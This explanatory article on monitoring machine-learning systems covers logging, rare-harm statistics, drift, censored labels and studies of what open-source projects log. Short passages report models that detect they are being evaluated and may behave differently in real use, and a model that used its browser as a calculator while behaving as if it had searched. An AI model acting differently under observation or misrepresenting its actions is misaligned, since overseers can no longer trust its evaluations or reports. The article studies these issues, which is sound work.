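# Reliability and safety metrics in machine-learning monitoring: what practitioners log and why they record them less than performance data

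## What is logged, and what counts as a reliability or safety metric

Machine-learning monitoring is the practice of collecting and analysing data from a machine-learning system in live use to check that it still works as intended. A system, such as a bank's fraud filter or a customer-service chatbot, is in production once its outputs affect people, other software or decisions. Researchers have studied what teams record about these systems by reading code, sending out questionnaires and interviewing engineers. They have mostly found that teams record accuracy, loss (the error score that training reduces) and response time far more often than harm or how dependable the answers are. The size of the gap is harder to state because researchers use "reliability" and "safety" to mean quite different things.

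### From a live event to a response

Logging means writing a lasting record of events, inputs, outputs or measurements. Monitoring depends on it, though a log may never be read. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* acknowledges that monitoring terms are used differently even within the company. *Signals*, a documentation page from OpenTelemetry, a project that builds tools for collecting such data, defines a log as the recording of an event, a metric as a measurement captured while the software runs, and a trace as the path of one request through the application.

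When a loan application reaches a bank at 14:02, the log entry records the time, the model version, the applicant's details, the score and the decision. A metric might be the bank's refusal rate between 14:00 and 15:00. The trace records the path of this one application from the web form to the database, then to the model, and then to the rule that turned the score into a refusal.

The difference matters when someone later has a question that nobody anticipated. An hourly refusal rate takes up almost no storage, but nobody can split it by age or postcode afterwards unless there are also log entries that include those details. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter on running large services, identifies metrics and structured logs (entries with fixed fields that a program can search) as the best fit for its engineers' basic needs.

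*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the bank, the team might choose to watch the refusal rate, with last month's 20% as the baseline and 30% as the threshold (define). Software inside the system writes each request and answer to storage (observe). Every hour, a program calculates the refusal rate and compares it with the threshold (detect). If the rate reaches 34%, an engineer gets a message or a line on a dashboard turns red (notify). Somebody reads the logs and traces to find out what changed (analyse), then repairs the data feed, retrains the model or goes back to its previous version (respond). An alert does not count as a response in this scheme, because it changes nothing about the system.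 Alerts about ordinary software are handled in much the same way. According to O'Reilly's edition of the Google chapter, when a system cannot repair itself, a person has to investigate the alert, decide whether the problem is real, mitigate it and look for the root cause.

This chain catches only what somebody designed it to catch at the start, which is a bigger problem for machine learning than for other software. A broken web server usually produces error messages, even for faults nobody planned for. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) stress in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems fail silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing. A loan model that starts to refuse the wrong people still produces scores on time and in the right format, and its refusal rate may not even change.

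A team may log something without monitoring it, or monitor it without being prepared to act on it. A study of source code can usually establish only that the team logs it.

### Testing and monitoring

Monitoring is often confused with testing. A team tests a system before release, as many times as it likes, on inputs it chose in advance and usually with the correct answers, or labels, already in hand. Monitoring starts when the system is in use. The team no longer chooses the inputs, and labels may come weeks later or never. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that teams need both testing and monitoring. Controlled tests leave out the variety of real use, the same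 input can produce different outputs on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The report defines monitoring as any kind of measurement after release, including field studies, whereas Google's definition covers real-time quantitative data such as error counts and processing times. The same metric can belong to both testing and monitoring. Accuracy, for instance, is calculated the same way in each, but a good test score in the log is weak evidence of how accurate the system is on a given day in use.

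### Four kinds of measure

A performance metric measures how well outputs fit the task. The usual one is accuracy, but recall, the share of real cases that the model found, is also used. Service reliability metrics measure whether the system is up and answers without errors. Output reliability metrics measure whether people can depend on the answers, including whether the model succeeds consistently at the same task, whether it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, and how well it handles unusual inputs. A safety metric measures harm or conditions that lead to harm, such as injuries, near misses, harmful outputs, or times when a person overruled the system.

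| Kind | Indicator | Formula | Data that a team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy | correct outputs ÷ all outputs with a known correct answer | outputs and labels |
| Performance | Recall | real cases found ÷ all real cases | outputs and labels, including labels for cases that the model passed over |
| Service reliability | Availability | time in service ÷ total time | regular checks that the system responds |
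| Service reliability | Error rate | failed requests ÷ all requests | a log of requests and whether each one succeeded |
| Output reliability | Expected calibration error | average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each confidence band weighted by its number of outputs | outputs, stated confidence and labels |
| Output reliability | Outcome consistency | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed | repeated runs of the same task, and labels |
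| Safety | Override rate | outputs that a person reversed ÷ outputs that a person reviewed | the output and the person's final decision |
| Safety | Violation rate | outputs that break a stated rule ÷ outputs checked | written rules, and a person or a model to judge the outputs |
| Safety | Harmful events per 10,000 decisions | 10,000 × harmful events ÷ decisions | incident or outcome records that staff can link to decisions |

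The service measures have long been used in ordinary software. Packt's *Applying monitoring principles in SRE*, a textbook chapter on site reliability engineering, lists four standard signals: latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how much of its maximum load the system is carrying). It defines an error as a request that fails completely or in part, so a wrong answer delivered quickly counts as a success.

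Expected calibration error takes a little more explaining. A well-calibrated model that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To measure the departure from that, a team sorts its N outputs into bands by stated confidence. Band b holds n_b outputs, with average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, and then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report 1 − ECE, so that a higher score is better. They study agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or calling other software. The consistency formula in the table is also theirs. An agent that succeeds on eight out of ten runs of a task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. They designed it this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The measure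 fits testing better than monitoring because a live system normally handles each request once, so a team has to arrange the repeats.

For safety they multiply frequency by severity:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99. So does an agent that commits a trivial one in 4% of tasks. Most people would not want to treat these two as equals, and the separate figures for frequency and severity are more use than the product. Rabanser and colleagues themselves keep safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an average would bury rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has a similar warning: most failures of agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a count of violations is a poor guide to the danger.

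A low override rate may mean that the outputs are good, or that tired staff accept whatever appears on the screen. The override rate is also easy to confuse with the "intervention rate", which Leest and colleagues list among the things teams capture and which measures actions the system itself triggered.

### An invented example: one day of hospital triage

In this fictional example, a hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 arriving patients a day into urgent and not urgent, and a nurse looks at every answer. About 100 of the patients are actually urgent. 150 patients are aged 75 or over, and 30 of those are urgent. One night, an update to the pharmacy's software empties the field that lists each patient's medication. The model treats an empty field as "no medication" and keeps sorting patients.

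| Measure | Usual day | Day after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Error rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy, all patients | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| False alarms | 50 of 900 | 41 of 900 |
| Urgent cases missed, under 75 | 7 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Urgent cases missed, 75 and over | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Patients flagged as urgent | 140 | 122 |
| Override rate, all patients | 3.0% | 3.4% |
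| Override rate, 75 and over | 4.0% | 8.7% |

Accuracy is the same on both days because the model makes 60 errors on each, and accuracy counts a healthy patient seen too soon the same as a sick patient left waiting. Without the medication data, the model rates everybody as slightly less ill. This removes nine false alarms and adds nine missed urgent cases, all of them among older patients, who take more medicines.

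Recall would reveal the problem, since it falls from 90% to 81% overall and from 90% to 60% for older patients. But the hospital can compute it only after doctors have recorded what was wrong with each patient, and for some patients they never will. On the evening itself, the team has the service figures, the overrides and the number of patients flagged as urgent. That last number has dropped from 140 to 122, which is only a clue, because fewer sick people may have come in. It is a proxy, a quantity that a team records because it cannot observe the one it cares about. Naveed and colleagues note that a team can see a shift in a model's outputs without labels, but that the shift does not establish that performance has got worse. The doubled override rate among older patients is a better clue, and a count of empty medication fields would have been better still, but nobody logged one.

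Calibration can also look good for the whole hospital when it is worse for one group of patients. Suppose the model gave 800 answers with an average confidence of 97%, and 776 of them (97%) were right. Its other 200 answers had an average confidence of 90%, and 164 of them (82%) were right. The expected calibration error is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. For the 150 older patients, though, the model's average confidence was 95% and it was right about 130 of them (87%), a gap of about eight points.

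Nurses moved seven of the twelve missed older patients up the queue. Two of the other five got worse while they waited. Those two harmful events put the day's rate at 20 per 10,000 decisions, compared with 5 per 10,000 over the previous month (15 events in 30,000 decisions). Two events in one day are too few to rule out chance.

Practitioners have met similar faults. In one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups, a team found that an outage in an upstream system had shifted its model's outputs, with more false positives in some customer groups and more false negatives in others. Another team noticed a drop in its model's throughput, a service measure, and discovered that one of the inputs was arriving empty. Throughput would not reveal the fault at the fictional hospital, where the model keeps answering at the usual rate.

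### Two kinds of reliability, three meanings of safety

On the day after the update, the triage model was up 99.9% of the time, so an operations engineer could fairly call it reliable, but it missed two in five of the urgent patients over 75. Rao and colleagues separate these concerns into two categories, "functionality" for whether the system still works as intended and "operational" for whether it maintains a consistent service across its infrastructure. Others use "reliability" for only one of the two. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and availability is not among their twelve metrics.

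Surveys of what teams record need to count service reliability, such as uptime, separately from output reliability, such as calibration. If a questionnaire asks whether a team logs "reliability metrics", an engineer with an uptime dashboard will correctly answer yes. A researcher who meant calibration would then conclude from uptime data that teams closely monitor the quality of answers.

"Safety" is even less clear, with at least three meanings. One is data protection. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "security & safety" whose suggested log entries are the encryption method and the time encryption takes. Later in the paper the category is called "reliability & safety", and the survey question under that heading is whether it is necessary to log the methods that protect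 sensitive data. These are reasonable to record, but they are data-protection measures and would not have shown the problem at the hospital.

Safety can also refer to how the model behaves. Naveed and colleagues define it as "harmful, adversarial, or policy-violating model behavior", which for a chatbot would include abusive text or an answer that breaks the operator's rules. A team can check the output for this without following up on what happened to anyone. A triage model that outputs only "urgent" or "not urgent" would pass nearly every such check.

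The remaining sense of "safety" concerns physical or social harm in the world, such as a patient deteriorating in the waiting room or applicants losing out on loans because of where they live. Aviation uses this meaning, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their own safety score falls somewhere between behaviour and harm. It covers damage an agent does while failing at a legitimate task, such as deleting data it should have left alone, but it relies on an AI judge to find violations during tests rather than counting people harmed. Naveed and colleagues place harmful impact on users in the application layer, separately from the "safety" of a model's outputs, so an injury after a wrong triage decision would seem to fall under what they call business and application impact. They use the word more loosely in their background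 section, which describes latency, availability and error rates as "operational and safety properties" of traditional software.

Whether teams log safety less than performance depends on what the researcher counted as safety. Security and safety made up about 1% of the calls to responsible-AI software that Foalem and colleagues found in open-source projects. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, safety is among the four properties that sources most often say teams or tools monitor. These findings are compatible because the first mostly concerns encrypted computation in public code, while the second concerns model behaviour and draws much of its material from vendors. Neither finding shows how often hospitals record harm to patients.

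## Statistical theory: what testing can show before release and monitoring after it

Tracking harm poses a statistical problem that tracking accuracy does not. Every labelled decision improves the estimate of accuracy, but if harm is rare, nearly every decision a reviewer looks at will be harmless. This problem affects testing and monitoring differently because they differ in at least five ways.

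| | Testing before release | Monitoring in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | The team picks them, and can include rare or dangerous cases on purpose | Users and events supply them, in whatever proportions they occur |
| Labels | Usually in hand | Often late, costly or missing, and sometimes dependent on what the system decided |
| Sample size | Limited by what the team can afford to run and label | Up to millions of decisions a day, few of them with labels |
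| Feedback from the system's own actions | Usually none, because nobody acts on a test answer | Each action can change what happens next, and so what ends up in the log |
| What the team can do about a failure | Fix it or hold back the release | Limit the damage and try to prevent a repeat |

Testing can reveal a failure before it hurts anyone. After release, the team can still restrict what the system does, which Naveed and colleagues list as a possible corrective action, but someone may already have acted on a wrong answer. Monitoring provides far more data than testing, but a million unlabelled decisions can be less useful than a thousand labelled ones.

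### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs, and a team runs n independent tests. All of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If the team sees no failures, it can take as its upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

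After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At a million decisions a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, a team would need three million tests without a failure.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, adds that the rule also works for subgroups, though the bound is much looser. If 1,500 of a hospital's 10,000 test patients were aged 75 or over and the system had no failures among them, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 1 in 500, however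 well it did on the other patients.

The 300 failures are a worst case, and it would be a mistake to plan around them as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper posted online in 2022, warns that such upper bounds can cause problems when people use them in further calculations. A Bayesian who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 100 failures a day after the same 10,000 tests. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, the estimate is about 50. The paper recommends starting from existing knowledge, which for a software team might be the failure rate of the previous version.

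The bound can also be too low. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording 100 originals are not independent, and may give little more information than 100 independent tests, for which 3/n is 3%. A team that restarts its count after every fix will eventually get a clean run by luck, even if the fixes did nothing. Some "passes" may also be failures that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an automated judge catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or 500 failures a day in the example.

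### Inputs that the tests left out

All of this assumes that live inputs resemble the test inputs. Suppose a system passes every test and then handles a million requests a day. If 1% of those requests are in a language that the tests never included, and the system fails on half of them, it will fail 5,000 times a day.

If the team knows how test inputs differ from live ones, it can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each test failure by how common that input is in live use, divided by how common it was in the tests. Suppose half of the patients in a hospital's tests were 75 or over, compared with 15% in live use. A failure on an older patient then counts as 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 of a failure, and one on a younger patient counts as 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 failures. Weighting cannot correct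 for types of input that the tests left out.

Li and colleagues mainly estimate instead how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. This suits systems that regularly fail in known ways and so cannot achieve a run of sessions without failures. They tried their method on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify a fairly weak guarantee, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

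Real inputs are better than invented ones for testing a model before release, but the software environment also has to match the live one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply, to forecast how often that model would misbehave once OpenAI released it. Forecasts and live rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 comparisons). The worst forecast for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the live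 one.

They also had a model guess whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise but will still overstate how well the model behaves in real use.

### Why accuracy is cheap to track and rare harm is not

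Suppose a team can label 1,000 live decisions, and 90% of them are correct. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, so the 95% confidence interval extends about two percentage points either side of 90%, which is precise enough to plot every week.

If the system also causes a harm once in 10,000 decisions, the chance that the same 1,000 decisions include at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. The team needs about 30,000 labelled decisions for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the same algebra as the rule of three.

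Estimating the rate of a harm takes far more data than observing one case. At a rate of one harm per 10,000 decisions, the team would need about 100 cases, and therefore about a million labelled decisions, to know the rate to within a fifth. If it labels 30,000 decisions a month, it should expect three harms a month, but it will count six or more by chance in about one month in twelve, so a real doubling of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

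So the same labelling budget can produce a useful accuracy chart and a harm chart that is almost always empty, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the system is safe.

### The false-alarm problem

Teams can instead have software check every decision for signs of harm. Suppose 100 out of a million decisions are harmful, and the software has 95% sensitivity (it catches 95 of the 100) and a 1% false-positive rate (it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless decisions). It would raise about 10,000 false alerts along with the 95 real ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

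*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of alerts that are real:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is how common the harm is, TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the false-positive rate decides nearly everything.

| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
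|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% at a 1% false-positive rate would lift precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests posted online in 2022, gives a more extreme example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it has perfect sensitivity and no false positives, every positive result is correct. A false-positive rate of just 1 in 13,000 cuts precision to 4.9%. Also lowering the sensitivity to 90% reduces precision only slightly further, to 4.5%.

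At three minutes per alert, 10,100 alerts take about 500 hours to review. If that many arrive every day, reviewing them requires more than 60 full-time staff. Staff who find that 99 alerts in 100 are false may also stop reading them carefully and miss the real ones.

The usual evaluation scores can hide this. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence by defendants, criticizes major validation studies for typically reporting how well a tool ranks people but rarely how many of its "high-risk" flags are right. The same problem affects detectors for hijacked AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with a respectable ranking score of 0.879 out of 1 that would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

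### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is risk-based sampling, which means reviewing more of the decisions that look dangerous. A reviewer with time for 1,000 of the million decisions would find 0.1 harms on average in a random sample, but about nine among the detector's alerts. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million.

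Harms that the detector missed are hard to count. In the example, there are five among about 990,000 unflagged decisions. If the reviewer checks 1,000 of those decisions and finds no harms, the upper bound from the rule of three is still almost 3,000 harms in the rest. Risk-based sampling finds harms with few reviews, but it is much less useful for estimating how many there are.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how reviewers who rarely see a positive case tend to answer "negative" more often, and so miss more of the real positives. Reviewers who see the same stream of mostly harmless cases also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second or third opinion helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Combining automatic labels with occasional trusted checks reduces the amount of trusted review needed but requires more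 data. For the guarantee described earlier, Li and colleagues cut trusted labels from 3,045 to 896, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

Teams can also count near misses. In the fictional triage hospital, the model misses about 300 urgent patients in an ordinary month, and 15 of them come to harm. A count of 300 has a margin of error of about 11%, compared with about 50% for a count of 15, so teams can detect a worsening much sooner by counting misses. But misses are a reliable proxy for harm only while the share that lead to harm stays about the same. If the nurses become slower to spot the model's mistakes, harm can rise while the number of misses stays level. If near misses come from staff reports, a campaign to encourage reporting will raise the count even when the system is no more dangerous.

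The last option is to combine signals. If two independent detectors with the same error rates must both fire, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The team gets about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, but misses five more harms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off for systems that match people against lists of suspicious attributes. In those systems, requiring more matches cuts false alarms very fast, but beyond a certain point it also loses true detections.

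Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alerts remain and precision is under 2%. A badly chosen combination can even be worse than a single detector. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI-generated images, the combined system had more than nine times the false-positive rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combined system's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for that component alone.

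### Why drift in the inputs does not prove lower accuracy

Inputs can be monitored immediately because they need no labels, but a change in them may do no damage. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 85% of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 93%. Accuracy falls to 91% if the self-employed share doubles to 40%, but rises to 94% if that share halves to 10%. A drift detector could raise an alarm in both cases.

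Large samples make such alarms more common. If customers' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the system handles a million customers a day, a rise of 0.1 years in the average age from one day to the next is about 3.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant but almost certainly irrelevant. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on filters for abusive text, likewise warns that a detectable shift does not always reduce safety.

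The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs stay the same. In a recession, for example, salaried applicants might fill in their forms exactly as before but repay less often. A detector that monitors only inputs cannot detect this change.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated both situations with streams of 20,000 records that changed halfway through. When only the inputs changed, the model scored 0.894 if left alone and 0.896 if retrained on 2,000 new labels. In one simulation where the rule linking inputs to answers changed, it scored 0.604 if left alone and 0.862 if retrained. The input-only detector missed every change of rule. The datasets were small and artificial, and Oda was testing his own method, but the detector's failure follows from the fact that it measures only inputs.

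*WATCH* (2025) therefore uses two monitors, one that tracks whether the model still fits the data and one that tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme change in the inputs. If only the first does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. A team needs outcome data to detect this second kind of change.

### Late, missing and hidden outcomes

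Late labels delay detection. Oda's method needed 1,300 records to detect a change of rule when labels arrived without delay, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late.

Early default figures can mislead. Suppose a bank grants 700 loans, of which 35 will default within a year, seven of them in the first three months. After three months, 99% of the loans look good, but only 95% will get through the year without defaulting. It is fairer to compare the three-month figure with that of earlier loans at the same age.

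Missing labels bias an estimate when the reason they are missing is related to the answer. Participants at workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said that people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users reply. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's 10,000 users are unhappy, and 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 1% of everyone else. The team receives 195 replies, and just over half are complaints. That share doesn't show how many users are unhappy, though changes in it may still be informative if response rates hold steady.

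The hardest case is a refused loan, because the system's decision prevents the bank from observing whether the applicant would have repaid. Statisticians would call this a censored label. Suppose the bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 665 of them repay. The model was right in 965 cases if all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, but in only 665 if all would have repaid. Its accuracy is therefore between 66.5% and 96.5%, and handling a million more applications in the same way would not narrow this range.

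Li and colleagues address a version of this problem in testing. When an automatic judge does most of the labelling, they require that every true failure has some chance of a proper check, because otherwise the judge could keep missing the same kind of failure. A bank that refuses everybody below a certain score never learns which of them would have repaid. It could lend to a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse, 15 people in this example, and count each as 20. This costs money when they default, and 15 people are too few for a precise answer. Some teams do withhold the system's action from a control group to learn what would have happened without it.

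Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would have done so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 45 of the 60. The records then show 15 patients who deteriorated and 85 apparent false alarms, so only 15% of the model's flags appear correct, when 60% were. More effective treatment would make the model look even worse. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are safe.

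In policing, the error can go in the opposite direction. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites research in which models trained on arrest records reproduced earlier over-policing. If police patrol a district more heavily because a model predicted more crime there, they will make more arrests, which then appear to confirm the prediction. A police force could in principle check the prediction by varying its patrols at random, but a hospital can hardly leave flagged patients untreated for comparison. It has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a doctor's later opinion on whether each patient had needed the treatment.

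## Code: what open-source projects log

A team cannot calculate any of these measures from data it never recorded. One way to find out what teams record is to read their source code, because lines called logging statements produce most of what a program logs. An example in Python, the usual language for machine learning, is `logging.info("Validation accuracy: %s", acc)`. Researchers can collect thousands of these statements from public projects without relying on anyone's memory of what they record.

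The study by Foalem and colleagues comes closest to counting safety logging this way, though its "security & safety" category mostly concerns encryption. They surveyed 22 practitioners and examined calls to specialised libraries, developer discussions, and logging statements, but only the logging statements show what a project logs.

### Calls to responsible-AI libraries

Foalem and colleagues first searched academic databases and the web for "responsible AI" libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as measuring bias or explaining a prediction. They found 37, and dropped any that were unpopular, inactive or not written for Python, which left 20. Then they searched GitHub, a site that hosts public code, for projects that import at least one of the 20. They found 215, and kept 85 after removing tutorials, student assignments and other small projects.

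A program extracted all 5,733 function calls to these libraries from the 85 projects. A function call is an instruction to run one piece of a library's code. Two researchers read the documentation for each function and assigned each call to one of four principles. The last column here shows the average calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Libraries | Function calls | Projects | Calls per project |
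|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 5,120 | 26 | 197 |
| Transparency and explainability | 10 | 439 | 47 | 9 |
| Fairness | 5 | 118 | 14 | 8 |
| Security and safety | 2 | 55 | 3 | 18 |

Privacy functions account for 89% of the calls, but nearly twice as many projects use explainability functions. Security and safety functions account for 1.0% of the calls and appear in three projects (3.5%), which make about twice as many calls each as the fairness projects do. The number of calls depends partly on how a library works, since one library may need twenty calls for a job that another does in one. The 93-to-1 ratio of privacy calls to security and safety calls therefore doesn't measure how much more developers care about privacy.

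A project's code can call a function without logging its result. For example, it can calculate how often a model approves men and how often it approves women, then display both rates without saving them.

Foalem and colleagues studied discussions in a separate collection of 4,787 machine-learning projects. They randomly sampled 382 of 44,877 "issues", the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. Only 31 of the 382 touched on any of the four principles: ten on transparency and explainability, nine on security and safety, seven on fairness and five on privacy. Privacy came last here, although it came first in the function calls, but the numbers are too small to rank the principles with any confidence. Foalem and colleagues define security and safety as resistance to attacks and malicious use, so that category could presumably include reports of ordinary security holes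 that put no one at risk of injury.

### What 340 logging statements recorded

To study logging itself, they searched the same 85 projects for calls to 20 logging libraries. They found 7,558 calls, of which 2,937 remained after they removed lines that only set up a logger. They sampled 340 of these, with each library represented roughly in proportion to its use. Of the sample, 250 calls came from Python's standard logging library, 50 from TensorBoard (a tool that charts training progress), and 40 from three other experiment-tracking tools.

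Two researchers first looked at 100 of the statements and drew up categories as they went. They read the message, the variables in it and the code around it. They then labelled the other 240 separately, and a third researcher settled the disagreements. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement one would expect from luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of statements that the two researchers labelled the same way, and p_e is the share they would have labelled the same way if each had labelled at random in the proportions they actually used. Chance agreement is high because nearly three quarters of the statements ended up in one category. Two people labelling at random in the final proportions would agree on about 56% of them. A kappa of 0.82 therefore means that the researchers agreed on about 92% of the 240 statements and disagreed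 on roughly 19.

That is good agreement, but it only shows that the two researchers applied the categories in the same way. Agreement could be just as high if both followed a rule that left out something important.

| Content of the statement | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric | 249 | 73.2% |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) | 48 | 14.1% |
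| Performance metrics | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns) | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

There is no category for safety, nor for fairness, privacy or explainability. Output reliability is missing too: no category covers calibration or consistency.

One logging statement in twenty records a performance metric (95% confidence interval about 3% to 8%). Most are ordinary messages, such as a note that a file has loaded. Performance metrics are logged more often than safety metrics in this sample, but the counts are only 17 and zero.

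By the rule of three, finding no safety metrics in 340 statements is compatible with a true share of up to 0.9%, or about 25 of the 2,937 statements. If each of the 14 fairness projects had exactly one statement that logged a fairness metric, a random sample of 340 would still miss all 14 about 18% of the time. If each of the three security and safety projects had one statement that logged its encryption, the sample would miss all three about 69% of the time. The sample is therefore reasonable evidence that fairness logging is rare in these projects, but very weak evidence about safety logging, even when safety means encryption.

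The "no metric" category may also contain safety records. A line that logs "emergency stop triggered" contains no measurement, so the two researchers would probably have put it in this category, although a robot maker would certainly consider it a safety record.

Foalem and colleagues also counted something as logged only if it went through a logging library. They describe a credit-risk project that saved its fairness metrics to a CSV file, and they did not count those metrics as logged. Under a broader definition that included any lasting record, they would count.

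### What the search could not find

The two libraries in the safety category are Syft, which lets people train models on data without collecting it in one place, and TF Encrypted, which runs models on encrypted data. CrypTen does a similar job to TF Encrypted, but Foalem and colleagues put it under privacy. The safety count could have been higher if they had put it under safety.

The problem came partly from the search terms, which included "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "explainability", but not "safety" or "reliability". None of the 20 libraries in the final set is a tool for catching abusive text or recording injuries, so the study could not have found either kind of logging among the function calls, however common it was.

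If the fictional triage hospital published its code, a researcher would find one line that logs the model's accuracy after training and another that logs each patient's score. But nurses enter their overrides in the patient-record system, and staff report injuries to an incident database that another department runs. A researcher who read only the logging statements would conclude that the hospital records performance and ignores safety, although it records both. If its engineers then added TF Encrypted to protect patients' data, it would count as a project that takes safety into account.

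The 85 projects are also unusual because they all import a responsible-AI library, so the percentages cannot be used as estimates for machine-learning projects in general. This selection makes the result on fairness more striking, since one would expect these projects to log fairness more than most, and 14 of them used fairness functions. The same reasoning does not apply to harm, because the libraries do not measure it.

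### Training code and live systems

The same group had already studied logging in machine-learning code without selecting for responsible AI. In *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023) collected about 21,000 logging statements from 110 projects and assigned a sample of them to stages of the model lifecycle. In *An Empirical Study of Logging Practice in CUDA-based Deep Learning Systems*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) did much the same for 33 deep-learning projects that run on graphics processors. Both studies found far more logging statements in training than in live use.

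| Stage | Foalem and colleagues, 2023 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 35.8% | 37.2% |
| Evaluation and validation | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| Deployment | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Monitoring a live model | no separate category | 0.7% |

Most of the remaining logging statements are in code that loads models, handles data, sets things up or is unrelated to machine learning.

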